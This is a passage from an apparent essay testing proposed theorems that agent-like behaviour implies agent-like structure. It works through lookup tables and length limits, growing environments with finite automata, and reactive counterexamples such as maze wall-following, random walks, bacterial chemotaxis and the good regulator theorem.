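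### Hashing, hybrids and guesswork

Readers of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* objected that the line between a table and a computation is arbitrary. One asked about a program that computes the remainder of x after division by N and then looks up the answer for that remainder. Harwood replied that this program is a hybrid, which differs from a pure table because many inputs share a remainder and so don't have separate rows. His example is the function that squares the last digit of a whole number. A program that extracts the last digit and looks up its square in a ten-row table has a fixed length and is right for every whole number. Harwood counts this program as actually computing the function, because extracting the digit captures something true about the function.

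Another reader extended the objection to hashing. A hash function is a short calculation that turns any string into one of a fixed number of values, so a table indexed by hash values has a row for every input, including those its maker never considered. The reader suggested that the number of different outputs gives a more robust minimum for a table's size, counting hashed tables. Harwood agreed that this number is the limiting factor for anyone who wants to rule out a table anywhere in the program.

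For policies, this concession makes the wider sense useless. A policy with four actions needs a table of at least four rows. Any such policy, including a planner, amounts to a calculation that sorts histories into four groups, followed by a four-row table that names an action for each group. A length limit can therefore exclude only pure tables, which do no sorting.

Hashing doesn't let tables get around the limit either. There are 4^K ways to assign four actions to K situations, but fewer than 2^(2K − 19) programs that are at least 20 bits shorter than the plain list of actions, which takes 2K bits. Programs that short can therefore reproduce fewer than one in 500,000 of the possible assignments. If a short program does get all K situations right, either the right actions follow a pattern that the program exploits, or the match is extraordinarily lucky. For this reason, *Towards a formalization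 of the agent structure problem* argues that a length limit should help, because a shorter policy may be a compressed version of the table, and the structure of the compression is then the structure of the policy. However, a short reactive rule might be able to exploit the pattern without any planning.

A third case is a program that can recognize the right answer but can find it only by trying every candidate, like someone solving an equation by substituting one number after another. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so Harwood missed the reader's point when he asked how the program could check an answer without having already calculated it. This program isn't a problem for the conjecture, because a policy that generates plans and uses a model to check each one is carrying out a crude search, and it can do this with very little code.

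Some readers doubted that it was worth distinguishing computing a function from looking it up in a table. One argued that for most practical purposes, calculating a function is just a very good compression of its table. Harwood answered that two AI systems could perform equally well in training, one by computing the best strategy and the other by looking it up, and still act differently on unfamiliar inputs. He conceded that the distinction is no longer interesting when a table covers every possible input, but pointed out that people don't store a response to every possible sensory input, and that language models can receive more sentences than they could store. The reader replied that knowing *which* algorithm a system uses almost always matters more than knowing whether it is a table, and that nearly all real programs mix the two. Harwood did not dispute this, and it is fair to conclude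 that a length limit alone achieves little.

### Where the limit has to fall

A limit can be too low. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair observes that a ten-line Python program can only do so much, so a very low limit removes every policy that performs well. The claim that all the remaining policies have agent-like structure would then be true only because none remain. A slightly higher limit might admit some competent policies but still exclude every agent, which would make the claim false. Altair therefore requires the limit to be at least the length of an actual agent.

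To meet this requirement, it is enough to write one agent, check that it reaches the required score in every environment of the class, and set the limit no lower than its length. The agent doesn't have to be the shortest possible. If a later version of the theorem uses a more varied class, the agent may need more code, and the limit would have to rise with it.

Suppose someone has written a suitable planner in 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. The limit n must then be at least 100,000, and to exclude the table it must also be below the table's length. Whether any number satisfies both conditions depends on how many situations the policy must handle. With four equally common actions, the minimum lengths are:

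| Distinct situations | Table storing histories and actions | Table storing actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 173,000 bits | 20,000 bits |
| 50,000 | 980,000 bits | 100,000 bits |
| 500,000 | 11.5 million bits | 1 million bits |

Below 50,000 situations, the table of actions is shorter than the planner, so every limit that admits the planner also admits the table. (The threshold is about 6,000 situations if the table also stores its histories.) The only remedy is a more demanding test, with more environments, longer runs or more varied observations. At 500,000 situations, any limit from 100,000 bits up to just under a million admits the planner and excludes the table. If there are ten possible observations and the table covers every history, it is shorter than the planner at four steps (about 22,000 bits) and longer at five (222,000 bits).

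Allowing imperfect scores narrows the range of usable length limits. If a policy needs to be right in only 90 percent of the 500,000 situations, a table can leave out about 13 percent of its rows and rely on its default action, which is right in a quarter of them. The upper end of the range falls from a million bits to about 870,000. The length limit in a theorem therefore can't be chosen independently of the performance threshold.

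The length of a program also depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for a particular enormous table, which would make that table the shortest policy, so a theorem has to fix the language before anyone picks the policies. Translating from one ordinary programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translating program, but this can be a serious error when the planner is only 100,000 bits long.

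An older result covers the tightest possible limit. Schubert (1974) showed that every computable function has a finite sample of inputs and outputs such that any *shortest* program for the sample computes the whole function. This follows from a counting argument. If the shortest program for the function has b bits, there are fewer than 2^(b+1) programs of that length or less. Each one that doesn't compute the function fails on at least one input, so a sample that includes one such input for each of them rules them all out.

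At its tightest, a length limit can exclude far more than tables, because a finite test can also eliminate every program that would go wrong later. But the test may have to be extremely large. For a program of a million bits, this argument allows for a sample whose size is a number with about 300,000 digits, whereas 500,000 situations are enough to exclude the table of actions. The sample also depends on the programming language, as Schubert notes. The result is about what the surviving programs compute, not how, so it doesn't show that any of them plans. A length limit also doesn't restrict running time, and a program can often be made shorter by letting it run longer, or faster by making it longer.

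### Letting the environment grow

The second way to exclude tables needs no length limit. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, by Dovetail research fellow Winter Cross, turns a version of Altair's robustness requirement into a theorem. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a talk on this work for 7 February 2026.

Cross starts from the observation that no score in a fixed finite environment can exclude tables, because some finite table always comes as close as one likes to the best possible score. The theorem therefore uses an endless sequence of finite environments, each containing the one before. New states form a layer around the old ones, and nothing can move from an old state into the new layer. A *starting condition* is an initial state together with a goal. If C_n is the set of starting conditions in the nth environment, the performance of a policy π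 there is the sum of its chances of success:

perf_n(π) = Σ P(success | c, π), over all c in C_n

This total can't fall as n increases, because it still includes the old starting conditions. Cross defines *robustness* as how fast the total grows in the long run. The total eventually stops growing for the least robust policies, and grows as fast as the number of starting conditions for the most robust ones.

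Suppose a maze has a sign at each junction showing which way to turn. The nth environment adds a starting point that is n junctions from its exit, and every route after the first needs both left and right turns. A policy that always turns left succeeds from at most one starting point, so its total never exceeds 1. A table with rows for the first hundred routes reaches a total of 100 and stays there. A policy that follows the signs reaches a total of n after n environments, so its total grows without limit.

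The proof that every table levels off in this way has three steps.

1. Each row of the table contains a history and a goal, so it belongs to one starting condition. A finite table can therefore mention only finitely many starting conditions. Call their number k.
2. On those k starting conditions the table can earn at most k in total, however large the environment becomes.
3. On any other starting condition, the initial state and the goal stay the same throughout the run, so the policy never receives an input that the table lists. It returns the default action at every step and does exactly as well as a policy that always returns that action.

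If π_d is the policy that always returns the table's default action d, then

perf_n(table) ≤ k + perf_n(π_d)

Since k is constant, the table's performance eventually grows no faster than that of its default action. A policy that outgrows *every* default policy can't be a lookup table of any size. (If every default policy fails everywhere, "outgrows" has to mean that the total increases without limit, since a table could otherwise beat zero with a handful of successes.)

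To draw a conclusion about structure from this, Cross assumes that the policy is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one character at a time and changes state as it goes. The input is the goal and the whole history, written as a string, and the policy returns the action assigned to the state where the automaton stops.

A lookup table returns its default action for all but finitely many inputs. A policy that isn't a table must therefore return at least two different actions for infinitely many inputs each. Only finitely many inputs have any given length, so some of the inputs for each of these actions are longer than the number of states in the policy's automaton. An automaton with 50 states that reads more than 50 characters must visit some state twice, and the path between the two visits is a loop it could repeat any number of times.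 Cross concludes that the automaton of a sufficiently robust policy contains at least two distinct "classifying" cycles, one for each action.

### How much structure two cycles amount to

The cycles need not be distinct. Cross argues that they differ because they belong to different actions, but both actions can lie on a single loop. For example, an automaton that turns left after an even number of characters and right after an odd number has two states and alternates between them. The proof establishes that for each of two actions, there is some loop the automaton can repeat any number of times before ending on that action, but the loop may be the same for both.

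Every finite automaton that accepts inputs of any length has at least one loop, even one that always returns the same action, so the theorem adds very little. A loop doesn't indicate skill either. The automaton that alternates between left and right has one, and its actions don't depend on the signs. The automaton that follows the signs also needs only two states, provided that the latest sign is the last character of the input. It ends in one state after a 0, which means left, and in the other after a 1, which means right. Cross uses an automaton of this form to illustrate the definition, and nobody would say that it contains a world model, a planner or a represented goal. Cross acknowledges that the structure is far from agency, and suggests only that a definition of agent-like structure might include features that recognize patterns across inputs.

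The class the theorem excludes is also defined by behavior. Cross calls an automaton an *atomic classifier* if it matches the behavior of some lookup table policy. The typical example has a tree of states, with a separate endpoint for each listed input and one default state for everything else. But any automaton that returns the same actions counts, however it is built. A planner that chooses the same action in all but a finite number of cases would be an atomic classifier. By contrast, Harwood's definition depends on what the program stores, so it can distinguish two programs that behave identically.

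For finite automata, behavior determines the smallest machine that can produce it. *Realizability for finite state reactive agents*, another post from the Dovetail fellowship, builds an automaton from a behavior by giving it one state for each group of histories that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow. The loops in that automaton depend only on which actions the policy returns, so finding them doesn't reveal how a real system, which might be a very different kind of program, produces those actions.

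The restriction to finite automata also raises the earlier problem of how to admit an agent. *Realizability for finite state reactive agents* gives a rule that no finite automaton can follow: return 1 whenever the number of 1s observed so far is a perfect square. The automaton would have to keep an exact count, which has no upper limit. An agent that learned about its environment by keeping exact counts forever would be excluded for the same reason, although one that rounded its estimates might not be. If the environment records the agent's actions and shows them to the agent later, the agent can use the environment as extra memory. Cross reports a similar theorem for pushdown automata, which have unlimited memory but can reach only the most recently stored item. Cross leaves Turing machines, which can compute anything a computer can, to future work.

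Measuring robustness by rate of growth is also a problem because it ignores constant factors. If every route in the maze had just one junction and half of the signs pointed left, always turning left would earn n/2 and following the signs would earn n. Following the signs would succeed twice as often, but both totals would grow at the same rate, so the theorem doesn't cover the better policy. It applies only when the share of cases in which any fixed action succeeds approaches zero as the environment grows. Using a growing environment is less restrictive. Cross says the same proof works for one finite environment with an ever larger set of goals, and a slightly altered proof covers a sequence of separate environments.

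Finally, nobody can observe unlimited growth. A table with 10²⁰ rows might keep improving through every environment that anyone has time to test. A limit on program length makes a finite test possible. In the original maze, each action is a left or right turn, which takes one bit, so a million-bit table holds at most a million rows. The nth shortest route needs n rows. If the signs follow no pattern, the table can cover only about the 1,400 shortest routes, so in a maze with 100,000 starting points it succeeds from about 1.4 percent of them. A program of under a million bits that succeeds from half of the starting points isn't a table of this kind. The two-state automaton that follows the signs succeeds from every starting point.

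## Testing the statement against short reactive rules

A length limit excludes lookup tables but not policies shorter than an agent. Many reactive rules, which choose an action from the current observation with little or no memory, are thousands of times shorter than an agent, and in some environments they perform perfectly.

### Sixteen bits that solve every maze without loops

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives a simple example in which the environments are mazes without loops, the score depends only on whether a policy ever reaches the end, and the policy follows the left wall.

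We can count the bits in this policy by treating a maze as a set of junctions connected by corridors. At most four corridors meet at a junction, at right angles, and a dead end counts as a junction with one corridor. When it arrives at a junction, the policy receives three bits showing whether there are openings to its left, ahead and to its right. It then moves left, ahead, right or back along a corridor to the next junction.

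A policy that follows the left wall takes the leftmost opening. Four of the eight possible observations include an opening on the left, so the action in those rows is "left". Two have an opening ahead but none on the left, so the action is "ahead". One has an opening only on the right, so the action is "right". The last is a dead end, where the policy turns back. Specifying one of four actions takes 2 bits, so the eight rows take 16 bits.

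The policy always finds the exit because each branch of a loop-free maze has only one way in and out. At a junction with left, straight and right branches, it explores the left branch first. When it comes back, the leftmost opening is the branch that was originally straight ahead, so it takes that next. It then explores the right branch and leaves by the corridor it entered from. A full tour therefore covers each corridor once in each direction, which takes 2m moves for m corridors, and the policy reaches the exit somewhere along the way.

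This policy has no memory, makes no predictions and doesn't represent the exit, because the run ends when it gets there. It lacks agent-like structure under both Wentworth's definition and Dovetail's. It would also pass any length limit that admits an agent. The planner in the previous section took 100,000 bits, over 6,000 times as many as this policy. Cross's growing environments don't exclude it either, because it succeeds in every loop-free maze, however large.

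A single loop can defeat the wall-follower. Suppose a maze has four junctions at the corners of a square, with a corridor along each side and a short spur leading outward from each corner. The exit is at the end of one spur. At every corner, a policy moving counterclockwise has the next side of the square on its left and a spur on its right. The wall-follower turns left each time and circles forever, although the exit is never more than three moves away. It has no memory, so it can't detect that it has been there before. Blocking one side of the square removes the loop, and the same 16-bit policy then solves the maze in at most 14 moves.

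*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* uses the wall-follower to argue that the environment class must be diverse. The example also shows that diversity isn't a matter of numbers, since there are infinitely many loop-free mazes and one short rule solves them all. By contrast, three mazes are enough to defeat every policy of this form. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 ways to fill in eight rows with four actions. Consider just the row for an opening on the left and another on the right, with a wall ahead:

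- If the action is "left", the policy circles forever in the square maze.
- If it is "right", the policy circles forever in the mirror image of that maze.
- If it is "back" or "ahead", the policy fails in a maze where it starts by arriving at such a junction from a dead end. It either shuttles between the junction and the dead end or keeps walking into the wall.

A class is demanding when the same observation requires different actions in different environments. This condition is easy to check for eight-row tables, but it doesn't exclude policies that choose at random.

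### Solving mazes without looking

A random walk picks one of the corridors at each junction with equal probability. It eventually reaches every junction of any connected maze, with or without loops. Aleliunas, Karp and colleagues (1979) showed in *Random Walks, Universal Traversal Sequences, and the Complexity of Maze Problems* that visiting every junction in a maze with n junctions and m corridors takes at most 2m(n − 1) moves on average.

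The proof counts each corridor as two one-way passages, one in each direction. The maze has 2m of these passages, and in the long run a random walk uses all of them equally often. Suppose the walk has just gone from junction u to its neighbor v. On average, 2m moves pass before it next goes from u to v, and in that time it must return to u and come back to v. A round trip between neighboring junctions therefore takes at most 2m moves on average. Now choose n − 1 corridors that connect all the junctions without forming a loop. A tour of these corridors consists of n − 1 round trips, so the average time for the whole tour is at most 2m(n − 1).

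With 100 junctions and 150 corridors, the limit is 2 × 150 × 99 = 29,700 moves. A policy with a map needs at most 99 moves to reach any junction. But both policies earn full marks if the score depends only on whether they ever reach the exit. The chance that the random walk has missed a junction after 59,400 moves is at most one half, because otherwise the average would exceed 29,700. Every further 59,400 moves at least halve that chance.

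How long the walk takes depends heavily on the maze. *On the Cover Time of Planar Graphs* (Jonasson and Schramm, 2000) cites general limits from about n log n to about 4n³/27 moves, where n is the number of junctions. For 100 junctions, these formulas give roughly 460 and 148,000 moves.

Random choice isn't essential either. If the corridors at each junction are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in any order, the policy can follow a fixed list of numbers. *On Traversal Sequences, Exploration Sequences and Completeness of Kolmogorov Random Strings* (Koucký, 2003) calls a list a *universal traversal sequence* for a class of mazes if it leads through every junction of every maze in the class, from any starting point and however the corridors are numbered. Stephen Cook asked in the late 1970s whether short ones exist, and Aleliunas and colleagues proved that they do. For mazes with n junctions and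 d corridors at each, their length need grow no faster than d²n³ log n.

Their argument is probabilistic, and a rough version of it gives a specific list length for mazes of 100 junctions with three corridors each. Such a maze has 300 numbered exits, each leading to one of 100 junctions, so there are at most 100³⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰ mazes, or 10⁶⁰² combinations of a maze and a starting point. A list of random moves can be divided into 2,000 blocks of 59,400 moves. In any one combination, each block misses at least one junction with probability at most one half, so the whole list does so with probability at most 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is slightly less than 10⁻⁶⁰². The sum of these probabilities over all combinations is below 1, so some list of this length, about 119 million moves, must visit every junction in every combination.

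Storing that list move by move takes about 190 million bits, so a length limit would exclude it. A short program might generate the list, but the probabilistic argument doesn't provide one. According to *On ad hoc routing with guaranteed delivery* (2008), Reingold later found a way to generate a closely related kind of list, in which each number is how many exits to count from the one the policy came in by. One fixed program produces a universal list for mazes of any size, using memory that grows only with the logarithm of n.

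These lists matter because the informal argument in Dovetail's *Agent* depends on no single sequence of actions succeeding in every environment. In mazes where every move can be undone and taking longer carries no penalty, no sequence does harm, and one list works in all of them.

### Penalizing delay and irreversible mistakes

A random walk reaches the exit of any finite connected maze with probability 1 if it can retrace its steps and has unlimited time, so success under those conditions doesn't imply agent-like structure. To rule out this counterexample, the performance measure must penalize delay, or the environments must allow mistakes that a policy can't undo.

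This affects one of the limits in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which expects agents to outperform heuristics as runs get longer. When the score counts only eventual success, the random walk catches up with the agent as runs get longer. Whether longer runs favor agents depends on whether being slow keeps lowering a policy's score.

The different policies need very different numbers of moves when each of 100 junctions has three corridors:

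| Policy | What it keeps or consults | Moves to reach the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a map | The map | At most 99 |
| Explorer that marks where it has been | A record of junctions and corridors | At most 300 |
| Random walk | Nothing | At most 29,700 on average |
| Universal traversal sequence | Its place in the list | At most about 119 million |

The explorer turns back whenever it meets a junction it has already marked, so it walks each corridor at most twice. It is a fairer comparison for the random walk than the planner is, because the explorer and the random walk both start without a map. The explorer would meet a deadline of a few hundred moves, but the fixed list would not, and in many mazes the random walk would not either.

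A penalty that grows with each move has a similar effect. Suppose the exit is at the far end of a single corridor of 100 junctions, and each move reduces the value of success by 1 percent. A policy that walks straight to the exit takes 99 moves and scores 0.37. A random walk takes 9,801 (99²) moves on average and scores less than 0.000002.

The wall-follower also takes 99 moves here, so delay doesn't exclude it. No policy without a map can do much better in loop-free mazes in general. Whatever order a policy explores the branches in, some maze has the exit in the last one, so the policy must walk every other corridor twice. Only repeated runs in the same maze reveal a difference. If the exit is one corridor to the right of the start and 98 other corridors lie to the left, the wall-follower takes 197 moves every time, while a policy that remembers the first run takes one move from then on.

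Memory of this kind needn't involve planning. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) studies simple learning algorithms that start with no knowledge of their surroundings. Earlier work had concluded that such algorithms can need exponentially many steps to find a goal. Koenig and Simmons prove that penalizing each action is enough to make the problem tractable. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a number for each action in each state and adjusts it after every move. The penalty lowers the number stored for each action it tries, which makes untried actions look better. Q-learning learns how good each corridor is without recording where the corridor leads. A delay penalty can thus favor learning without forcing a policy to plan.

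Recovering by luck is harder when mistakes are irreversible. Koucký notes that universal lists must be exponentially long if some corridors are one-way. Suppose a policy has to pass 20 junctions, each with one exit leading onward and another leading back to the first junction. A random walk needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes 2,097,150 moves on average. Every possible string of 20 choices is the right one in some maze, so a fixed list must contain them all and needs at least 1,048,595 moves. A policy that remembers which exits were wrong gets through in at most 230 moves.

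If each wrong exit ends the run, the random walk succeeds about once in a million attempts. A careful explorer does no better when nothing distinguishes the exits beforehand. Irreversible mistakes are therefore a useful test only if the environment provides evidence for avoiding them. If a light appears above each safe exit, a rule of a few bits can follow the lights. A policy needs memory if the clue for the last junction appears at the third, and it may need to search if the clue is a map with no route marked on it.

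The performance threshold can be set by fixing a set of reactive rules in advance, calculating the best score that any of them reaches, and choosing a threshold above it. This is better than requiring only that "no reactive rule can pass" and then treating every policy that passes as an agent, which would be circular. A computer can try all 65,536 eight-row tables. Adding one bit of memory doubles the number of rows and raises the number of possible policies to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, so anything much larger would require a proof. The policies that pass may still be reactive rules with slightly more memory.

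### Rules that work outside mazes

Bacteria can find food with very little memory. In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, John Wentworth describes how *E. coli* does this. The cell is too small to measure accurately which way the sugar concentration is rising, so it tracks the concentration as it swims. It keeps going if the concentration is rising, and if it is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This is enough to bring the bacteria in a tray to a sugar cube.

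What the cell remembers is roughly one number, the recent level of sugar, and the memory lasts a few seconds. In Wentworth's simplified account, molecules on the cell's surface gain phosphate groups when they sense sugar and lose them at a steady rate. If the concentration stays high, the number of phosphates drifts back to its usual level. A raised number therefore shows that the concentration is *rising*, whatever its absolute level. (Biologists attribute the slow adjustment to methyl groups on the cell's receptors, but the principle is the same.)

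Even a weak tendency to move toward the exit saves a lot of time. In the single corridor of 100 junctions, if the policy moves toward the exit with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, the average time falls from 9,801 moves to about 480, which is within five times the planner's 99. A penalty for delay has to be strict to exclude a policy like this. A smaller sugar source nearby, which can hold the cell away from a larger one, or a poison that the cell can't sense is a better obstacle.

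Biologists call this behavior chemotaxis, and it is a less decisive counterexample than the wall-follower. According to Wentworth, biologists describe the cell as having an internal model and making decisions, but the equations they write for it are simple systems with some feedback. He finds it plausible that the cell is agent-like, as intuition suggests, but says we lack a method for reading goals or world models out of the equations. The stored sugar level could be called a minimal world model, since it indicates whether carrying on will help, but a planner is much harder to find.

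Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that engineers could build capable robots without a central model of the world. He built his robots' behavior in layers, each connecting sensors to actions. One layer kept a robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third steered it toward distant places. A robot that can look again at any moment has less need to store what it saw. This approach works well when the relevant facts are in view and mistakes are easy to correct, but it doesn't show how a robot could avoid an irreversible mistake that its sensors can't detect in advance.

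Classical planning provides more recent, quantitative examples. In a classical planning task, a program is given the starting state, the goal and the exact effects of every action, and must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A *general policy* solves a whole family of such tasks with one set of rules. Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner developed a form whose rules refer to features, such as the number of undelivered packages, rather than to particular objects. In *Prompt, Prove, Patch*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues had a language model propose policies of this kind for 15 families of tasks. A checker returned any state where no rule applied and any loop where the policy could get stuck, and the model revised its rules.

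The resulting policies have between 4 and 31 rules. The one for a truck delivering packages on a grid has four:

1. If the truck is carrying a package that belongs here, unload it.
2. If it is carrying a package that belongs elsewhere, move closer to the destination.
3. If it is empty and an undelivered package is here, pick it up.
4. If it is empty and no undelivered package is here, move closer to the nearest one.

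The model developed these rules on grids of size 2 to 5 with up to four packages. The rules then solved all 100 test tasks on grids of size 9 to 13 with 8 to 12 packages. Across all 15 families, the policies solved 1,370 of 1,410 test tasks. Two leading planners, limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, solved 1,207 and 1,170. In the Floortile family, the policy solved all 100 tasks and the planners solved none.

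All 40 failures came from Driverlog, where drivers, trucks and packages have separate destinations. The policy can measure the distance from a group of drivers to a group of destinations, but it can't match each driver to the right one. If one driver is at another's destination, the distance is zero even though the driver is in the wrong place. As with the loop in the maze, the policy can't distinguish two situations that call for different actions.

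These policies are strong evidence that a few rules can replace a long search, but they still have some agent-like structure. The rules specify how the features should *change*, so the program that carries them out needs a model to predict what each available action would do, one step ahead, before picking one. The features also refer to the task's goal. Some of them measure the shortest route between two places, and calculating that on a road network is itself a search, though on an open grid the truck could compare coordinates instead. A policy with few rules can therefore still depend on both a model and a planner.

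Drexler and colleagues counted a task as solved if it was completed within the time limit, however long the solution was. The truck picks up a package only when the truck is empty. Even if it could hold ten packages, it would make ten trips to carry ten of them from one corner of the grid to the opposite one.

### Bombs, pathogens and a hostile civilization

Adam Jermyn's replies to Flint's bomb and pathogen examples, in the comments under johnswentworth's post, suggest two more conditions: a policy's actions should depend on the situation, and the policy should hold up against opposition. Both conditions respond to particular examples, so they should also be tested against counterexamples they weren't designed for.

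The bomb already fails Kwa's condition, so no new condition is needed to exclude it. Another commenter, Eigil Rischel, noted that high entropy basically means a large share of the possible states, while Kwa requires a small one. For example, shaking a box of 100 coins will almost always leave between 40 and 60 heads, but about 96 percent of all possible arrangements fit that description, so the shaking has hardly steered the coins at all.

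Requiring actions to depend on the situation matters more when brute force produces a specific result, like a press that flattens every object put into it. A commenter called Shmi proposed a black hole, which draws matter into a tiny region and, being mostly vacuum, has no obvious place for a world model. Physicists assign black holes enormous entropy, so this example may also fail Kwa's premise. The requirement also excludes universal traversal sequences, and since these have nothing to do with bombs, that is a good sign that the requirement is principled.

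Requiring the policy to respond to its observations is too weak, because a bomb can satisfy that with a light sensor that delays the explosion by two seconds after dark. It is better to apply the requirement to the environments and the score, so that no fixed sequence of actions reaches the threshold in every environment. Anyone can check this without looking inside a policy, and it makes the assumption behind *Agent* an explicit part of the premise. The wall-follower and the bacterium still satisfy the premise.

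Opposition is harder to define. Thane Ruthenis, the reader who proposed the example of a thermostat facing a hostile civilization, wanted the system either to face powerful opposing influences or to be able to work out strategies against arbitrarily complex ones.

Power and complexity are different requirements. Suppose the thermostat controls a 3-kilowatt heater and the civilization can remove heat at no more than 2 kilowatts. Whatever method the civilization uses, the temperature drops, the heater comes on and the room warms up. An ordinary thermostat is enough because every attack affects the temperature, which is the one thing it measures. If the civilization can remove heat at 4 kilowatts, no policy can keep the room warm, not even the best planner's. A third commenter, tailcalled, made the related point about the bomb that optimization seems to require enough "energy" to control whatever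 it acts on.

The contest tests for structure when attacks don't show up in the measurement. Someone could hold a candle under the thermostat's sensor, so that it reads 25 degrees while the room freezes. A policy with a model of how sensors and candles work could detect that the reading rose too fast and check the temperature another way. The condition should therefore allow attacks that a rule based on the current reading would miss, but limit the opponent's strength to what some policy can withstand.

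With those limits, adding an opponent does more than rule out the pathogen. An opponent who can open one door in a loop-free maze can create the loop that traps the wall-follower, and one who can place sugar can lure a bacterium away from a better source. Altair's framework already allows this, because an environment's dynamics can include an opponent that responds to the policy's actions. The runs must also be long enough for the opponent to adapt, as immune systems do to a pathogen.

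Allowing any opponent would make the test useless, and can even favor a policy that doesn't plan. Suppose that in each round a policy picks heads or tails and scores a point if its opponent picks the same. An opponent that can simulate a deterministic policy will beat it every time, however well the policy plans. A policy that tosses a fair coin scores half the points on average against every opponent, and no policy can guarantee a higher average. A theorem that tests policies against opponents therefore has to specify which opponents it allows, and set a score that some policy can reach against them but a coin toss can't.

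## Testing the statement against narrow goals and environments

A policy can score well because the test is very easy. It can get the best possible score without knowing how its environment works if only one goal counts, if only the next moment counts, or if the same answer is nearly always right. Testing it in more environments of the same kind doesn't help, just as adding more loop-free mazes doesn't rule out the wall-follower. The good regulator theorem of 1970, the best-known theorem connecting good control with models, has this problem.

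### A controller that never changes its action

In the cybernetics paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby set out to prove that nobody can control a system well without making a model of it. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

In their setting, a system is in some state S, each state has a fixed probability, and the regulator sees the state and takes an action R. The state and the action together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by its entropy. Take a controller that can heat a room, cool it or do nothing:

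| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 20° | 25° | 30° |
| Do nothing | 15° | 20° | 25° |
| Cool | 10° | 15° | 20° |

Suppose mild, hot and cold days are equally common. The controller does nothing on mild days and cools the room on hot ones, but on cold days it tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing. The room is then at 20 degrees on five days in six, on average, and at 15 degrees on the rest, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

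The proof generalizes this example. If a regulator sometimes takes two actions in the same state and they lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome in each state. Several actions may lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby call it unnecessarily complex to choose among them at random. Without this randomness, the action depends only on the state, so R = h(S) for some function h. They call the regulator a model of the system because h maps the system's states to the regulator's actions.

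But h can map every state to the same action. Suppose the controller can also seal the room behind heavy insulation, which keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather. A controller that always seals the room achieves zero entropy without any randomness, so it satisfies the theorem's conclusion. Yet its actions carry no information about the weather, and it would work just as well without a thermometer. Harwood makes this objection in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* (2024), and concludes that the result is about random variables and entropy rather than models. He also repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F, which is an excellent regulator by the entropy measure.

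A controller that does vary its actions needn't have a model either. The one in the table needs only three rows. Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that only copied the system's state as its output would also count as a model. Conant and Ashby admitted that, with so many definitions of "model" to choose from, one could "make practically any assertion one likes" and make it true by adjusting the definitions. They believed their definition was natural enough to avoid this, but their theorem is still close to Garrabrant's empty one.

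Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any agent that performs a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. The theorem is about how agents can be interpreted, so it would not meet Wentworth's demand for a model that is actually there.

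### Storing information before knowing the game

Wentworth's repair starts with two small changes. The regulator receives evidence about the system's state instead of seeing it directly, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and then acted on those probabilities. But if it has only one decision to make, it can go straight from the evidence to the action without calculating them.

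To close this gap, Wentworth gives the regulator information in two rounds. The regulator first receives evidence X and stores some information M. It then receives a second input Y, which determines the "game", meaning the decision it faces. It must choose its action using only M and Y.

A greenhouse controller receives one of four evening forecasts, which put the chance of frost at 10, 40, 60 or 90 percent, and it can't consult the forecast again later. If its only task is to decide whether to cover the plants, and covering them is worthwhile when frost is more likely than not, it can choose the action in advance and store only that choice, which takes a single bit.

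Now suppose that a request arriving at midnight may ask for any one of three decisions. Draining the pipes is worthwhile above 25 percent, covering the plants is still worthwhile above 50 percent, and running a heater is worthwhile above 75 percent. The right decision about the pipes differs between the 10 and 40 percent forecasts, the one about the plants differs between 40 and 60, and the one about the heater differs between 60 and 90. To be right every time, the controller has to remember which of the four forecasts it received, which takes two bits.

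The general proof follows the same reasoning. If two pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, some game requires different actions, so the regulator must store different information. If they lead to the same probabilities, the best action is the same in every game, so storing different information would be wasteful. The stored information is therefore the same exactly when the probabilities are the same:

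M(x) = M(x′) if and only if P(S | x) = P(S | x′)

Wentworth concludes that M encodes the probabilities themselves. The proof requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in two rounds, and pressure to store as little as possible. The games must also vary enough that, for any two pieces of evidence that imply different probabilities, the best action differs in at least one game.

For this last condition, the diversity that matters is in the decisions' thresholds. A controller needs to keep only one bit to make a hundred decisions that all depend on whether frost is more likely than not, but it needs two bits to make three decisions with well-chosen thresholds. The condition is very demanding if applied in full, because if two forecasts put the chance of frost at 41 and 42 percent, some decision must have its threshold between them.

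The repaired theorem still doesn't show that agent-like behavior implies agent-like structure. The controller can label the four forecasts with arbitrary symbols and look up each action in a table of 12 rows, one for each combination of a symbol and a decision. It then stores the right information but never plans with it. That information concerns the state of the system, not how the system responds to actions, unless the regulator is also uncertain about the environment's rules. The theorem also depends on the pressure to store little, because a controller with spare memory could keep the forecast word for word.

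### A million goals about the next state

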